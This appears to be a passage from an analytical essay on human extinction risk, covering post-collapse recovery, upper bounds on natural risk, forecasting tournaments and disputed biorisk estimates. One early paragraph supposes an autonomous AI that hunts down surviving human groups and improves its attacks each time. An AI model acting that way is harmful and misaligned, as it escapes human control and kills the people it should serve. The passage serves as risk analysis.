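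Several disasters could also coincide, but Rodriguez leaves out the possibility of a separate second catastrophe. Another reader of her analysis suggested that a partial collapse might be more dangerous than a complete one, because some groups could regain access to weapons of mass destruction before anyone had restored law or treaties. Rodriguez thinks the survivors would be too scattered for such weapons to kill them all. She is less confident of this if only one region, such as part of Australia, remained habitable.

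An adversary that kept acting would be worse than any of these natural dangers because it could search for the people it had missed. If an AI could operate without human help, which RAND's researchers consider a requirement for causing extinction, it could attack one group after another and improve its methods each time. Distance would slow it down, but the groups' chances of survival would no longer be independent. Rodriguez expects scattered survivors to find one another by lighting fires on high ground and repairing radios. Fires and radio signals would also reveal their location to an adversary, and groups that stayed hidden might remain too small to last.

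### Rebuilding industry

A population could survive indefinitely without ever rebuilding what it had lost. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that recovery would not have to reproduce today's institutions or technology. Humans lived without industry for about 300,000 years, so failing to restore it would not by itself kill the survivors.

People who doubt that industry would return usually point out that much of the coal, oil and ore that was easiest to reach has already been used. Early industrial countries could dig coal close to the surface, but much of what remains lies deeper and takes machinery to extract. Metals are less of a problem because survivors could salvage iron and copper from buildings, cars and cables, often in a purer form than ore, whereas burnt fuel can't be reused. Survivors could use charcoal, water power and wind, and a small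 population would need much less energy, but nobody knows whether these sources could support a second industrial revolution.

History gives more reason to expect farming to return than industry. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, but sustained industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Survivors would have some advantages over the first industrialists, since they would know that engines and vaccines were possible and would have books and broken machines to study. But they would need enough spare food for some people to do work other than farming.

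*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models recovery using the share of knowledge, technology and resources that survives a collapse and the delay before rebuilding. If a civilisation functioned for 1,000 years between collapses and took 500 to recover, it would function two-thirds of the time. Cutting the delay to 100 years would raise this to 91 per cent. The paper argues that people can improve both the share and the delay in advance, for example with "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, already holds more than a million seed samples. The model shows how much more of the time a civilisation would function if it recovered faster, but not whether a kit would speed recovery. Nobody has tested whether a village of inexperienced survivors could use one.

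If the survivors never rebuilt, their descendants would remain exposed to rare natural disasters that an industrial society might prevent, such as a large asteroid impact. Such a disaster could eventually end the species, but it might not happen for millions of years.

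## What the probability estimates are worth

Published estimates of the chance that disease will end humanity within about a century range from 1 in 30 to less than 1 in 8,000. Nobody can check them against past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct. Natural dangers are easier to assess, since humans have survived them for a very long time.

### A ceiling on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how large the natural risk could be, given the age of our species. If the risk each year is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is

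e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, which makes higher risks doubtful without ruling them out. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk could be far lower.

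One objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can count how long it has lasted. If science takes a very long time to develop, anyone able to do this calculation will belong to a species that has already survived a long time, however dangerous the world is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that observers in a very dangerous world would mostly have short records. Suppose science takes a million years to develop on average, but a species typically dies out after 1,000. Almost no species would develop science, and nearly all that did would have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years would still be very surprising. When the researchers assumed that science arrives by a single chance event, the bias raised their ceiling from 1 in 14,000 to at most about 1 in 12,000, however rare that event was.

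The reply fails if science can't arrive early. If science always took 195,000 years to arrive, a record of 200,000 years would show hardly anything. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The timing of cultural change can therefore vary a great deal, although science took far longer to appear than art.

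Other species provide a better check, because their survival has little to do with whether humans became scientists. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the highest extinction rate cited for mammals is about two per million species-years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years. These figures are all consistent with a risk well below the ceiling.

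The ceiling applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk, so it doesn't cover technologies our ancestors never faced. President Kennedy thought there was at least a one in three chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to nuclear war. If only one such war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, well above the ceiling. The one in a thousand figure is invented, but we can't use 200,000 years of survival without nuclear weapons to show that it is too high.

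The historical record is only a partial guide to the risk from natural disease, because aircraft can now carry an infection that would once have stayed in one valley. *Extinction of the human species* reports a warning from the researcher Seth Baum that the upper limit drawn from that record does not account for how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. Still, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that natural disease could pose a risk of more than 1 in 1,000 a year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

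### Guesses about engineered disease

The best-known figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who also worked on the natural ceiling. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. These are one person's judgements, and they cover both human extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors.

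An older set of estimates comes from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the results in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) but call them "highly subjective and unreliable", partly because nobody had tested how well the respondents judged probabilities.

The most careful attempt so far is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Bridget Williams, who reported the results on biological risks with the institute, compared them with earlier estimates.

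| Who judged | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | To 2120 | 1 in 30 |
| Participants at the 2008 conference | Extinction from an engineered pandemic | To 2100 | 1 in 50 |
| Seven specialists in biological risk, 2022 | Extinction from any disease, natural or engineered | To 2100 | About 1 in 100 |
| More than 70 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from any disease, natural or engineered | To 2100 | About 1 in 8,300 |

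Little of the spread comes from the rows measuring somewhat different things. The specialists and the superforecasters answered the same questions, and their medians still differed by a factor of 84.

The superforecasters gave a 1.8 per cent chance that disease would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period this century. They considered this about 150 times as likely as extinction from disease.

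Figures for nanotechnology are much rarer. The 2008 participants gave a 5 per cent chance that weapons made with molecular nanotechnology would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.5 per cent for an accident. They therefore thought these weapons more than twice as likely to cause extinction as engineered disease, although nobody had built one or knew how to. The 2022 tournament asked about AI, nuclear weapons and biology instead. The 5 per cent is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the omission of nanotechnology from the later tournament doesn't show that the danger has gone.

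In 2024, RAND published an assessment of global catastrophic risk that Congress had required by law. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, but does not treat nanotechnology as a separate hazard. Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues wrote it by reviewing research instead of polling anyone, and they titled one section "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". They concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably grow further over the next decade. A judgement about direction is easier to defend than a number, but a government can't use it to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million. According to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, the law defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than the definition in Ord's book.

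Newer surveys mostly ask about much smaller disasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts and 22 general forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models acquired certain abilities. A hundred thousand deaths would be about one person in 82,000 worldwide, so these estimates are of very little use for judging the risk of extinction.

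In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause, by 2050, an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers as 62 per cent for experts and 70 per cent for superforecasters. The superforecasters gave the higher estimate here, so their low figures for extinction don't come from a general habit of playing down danger.

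### Why the gap did not close

Fourteen specialists in biological risk began the tournament, eight of them graduate students, but only seven completed the final survey, so one or two people changing their minds could move their median estimate a good deal. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the specialists as typical of their field.

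Nobody knows the reasons behind either figure. The organisers feared that written arguments about how disease might kill everyone would be dangerous, so they asked for these forecasts in separate surveys, without explanations. The two groups did discuss narrower questions, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons, and their forecasts on those were fairly similar. Williams suggests that one group may have failed to connect its overall estimate with its views on particular routes, or that the specialists had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a disease.

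Four months of argument hardly changed either side's estimates of the risks that participants could debate. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider this consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. People who gave high figures for one danger tended to give high figures for the others, so some of the disagreement may reflect a general view of how dangerous the world is more than anything particular to biology.

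Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. These results therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' answer. People who did well on these questions were also no more likely to hold any particular view about extinction. Both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

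The wording of a question can affect the estimates even more than who answers it. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, estimates of extinction risk from members of the public fell by a factor of about a million when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody has shown how much smaller it would be.

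### From small attacks to extinction

Instead of asking people, Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to calculate the risk from past attacks. Deaths in wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, in which the share of attacks that kill more than x people is

x^(−α)

For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, they take α to be 0.5. Each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll then makes attacks about three times rarer. The share of attacks that kill more than five billion people would be 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), or about 1 in 71,000. They assume one attack a year and guess that a tenth of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction. This gives an extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million a year, or 1 in 7,000 over a century.

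The estimated risk depends heavily on α. With their value for wars, 0.41, it is about seven times higher. With 0.6 it is about nine times lower, and with 1 it is about 70,000 times lower. A handful of large attacks is too little data to estimate α precisely, and the same curve may not hold from a few deaths to five billion.

The formula also assumes that every attack kills somebody. Of the 42 bioterrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014 in the record that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only the anthrax letters of 2001 were deadly, killing five people. If only one attack in 42 is deadly, the estimate falls to about 1 in 30 million a year. The guess that a tenth of the largest attacks would end in extinction also looks high, since Luisa Rodriguez thought that even the loss of 90 per cent of humanity was very unlikely to lead fairly directly to extinction.

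Other things would push the figure up. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their calculation conservative because it assumes that future attackers will be like past ones, when the main worry is that technology will make biological weapons much easier to build, which a curve fitted to past attacks cannot include. They also estimated the risk from pandemics started by laboratory accidents at between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million a year, but this relies on a "somewhat arbitrary" guess that one such pandemic in 10,000 would threaten humanity's existence. Their lowest figure is about 12,000 times smaller than the 2 per cent from the 2008 survey, which they also use.

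### Thin arguments and near-zero figures

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, searched Ord's chapter for the argument behind 1 in 30 and concluded that there was hardly any. Ord describes laboratory accidents, for example, which show that a bad pandemic could start by accident but not that it could end the species. Ord also mentions the 9,000 scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme but leaves out an expert's verdict that they never produced a weapon able to change the outcome of a battle. Thorstad points out that even the power law gives a risk more than 200 times lower than Ord's.

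Thorstad also rejects Ord's claim that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. Strictly speaking, he is right, because the cult meant to spare its own members. But it had only several thousand, close to the number of survivors at which the tournament would have counted humanity as extinct.

His criticism of the 1 in 10,000 estimate for natural pandemics is weaker. He says nobody believes that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. One reader replied that the fair comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier. The same reader objected that studies of amateur biology in the 2020s can't show what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. Another reader answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too.

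Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that not knowing the risk should not reassure us. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the risk is really 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error. Anyone who proposes a very small figure therefore has to be extremely confident in the reasoning behind it, and nobody can be that confident about the biology of 2085.

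This is a sound objection to a near-zero estimate, but it doesn't support Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. The figure of 11 in a million came from assuming that the risk might be 1 in 1,000, and that assumption also needs a reason. Thorstad argues that Ord gives too little reason for his estimate, and the replies don't answer him.

Some decisions depend on which estimate is used. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion over a century to bring the world's health systems up to a minimum standard, which they assume would cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth. If future benefits count for 5 per cent less each year, preventing extinction this way would cost between $1,300 and $52,000 per year of life saved using the 2008 survey's estimates, and between $190,000 and $500,000 using the power-law estimates. Rich countries typically consider anything under $100,000 reasonable. But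 the World Bank estimates that the same improvements would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics, so a government could have good reason to pay for them whichever extinction estimate is right.
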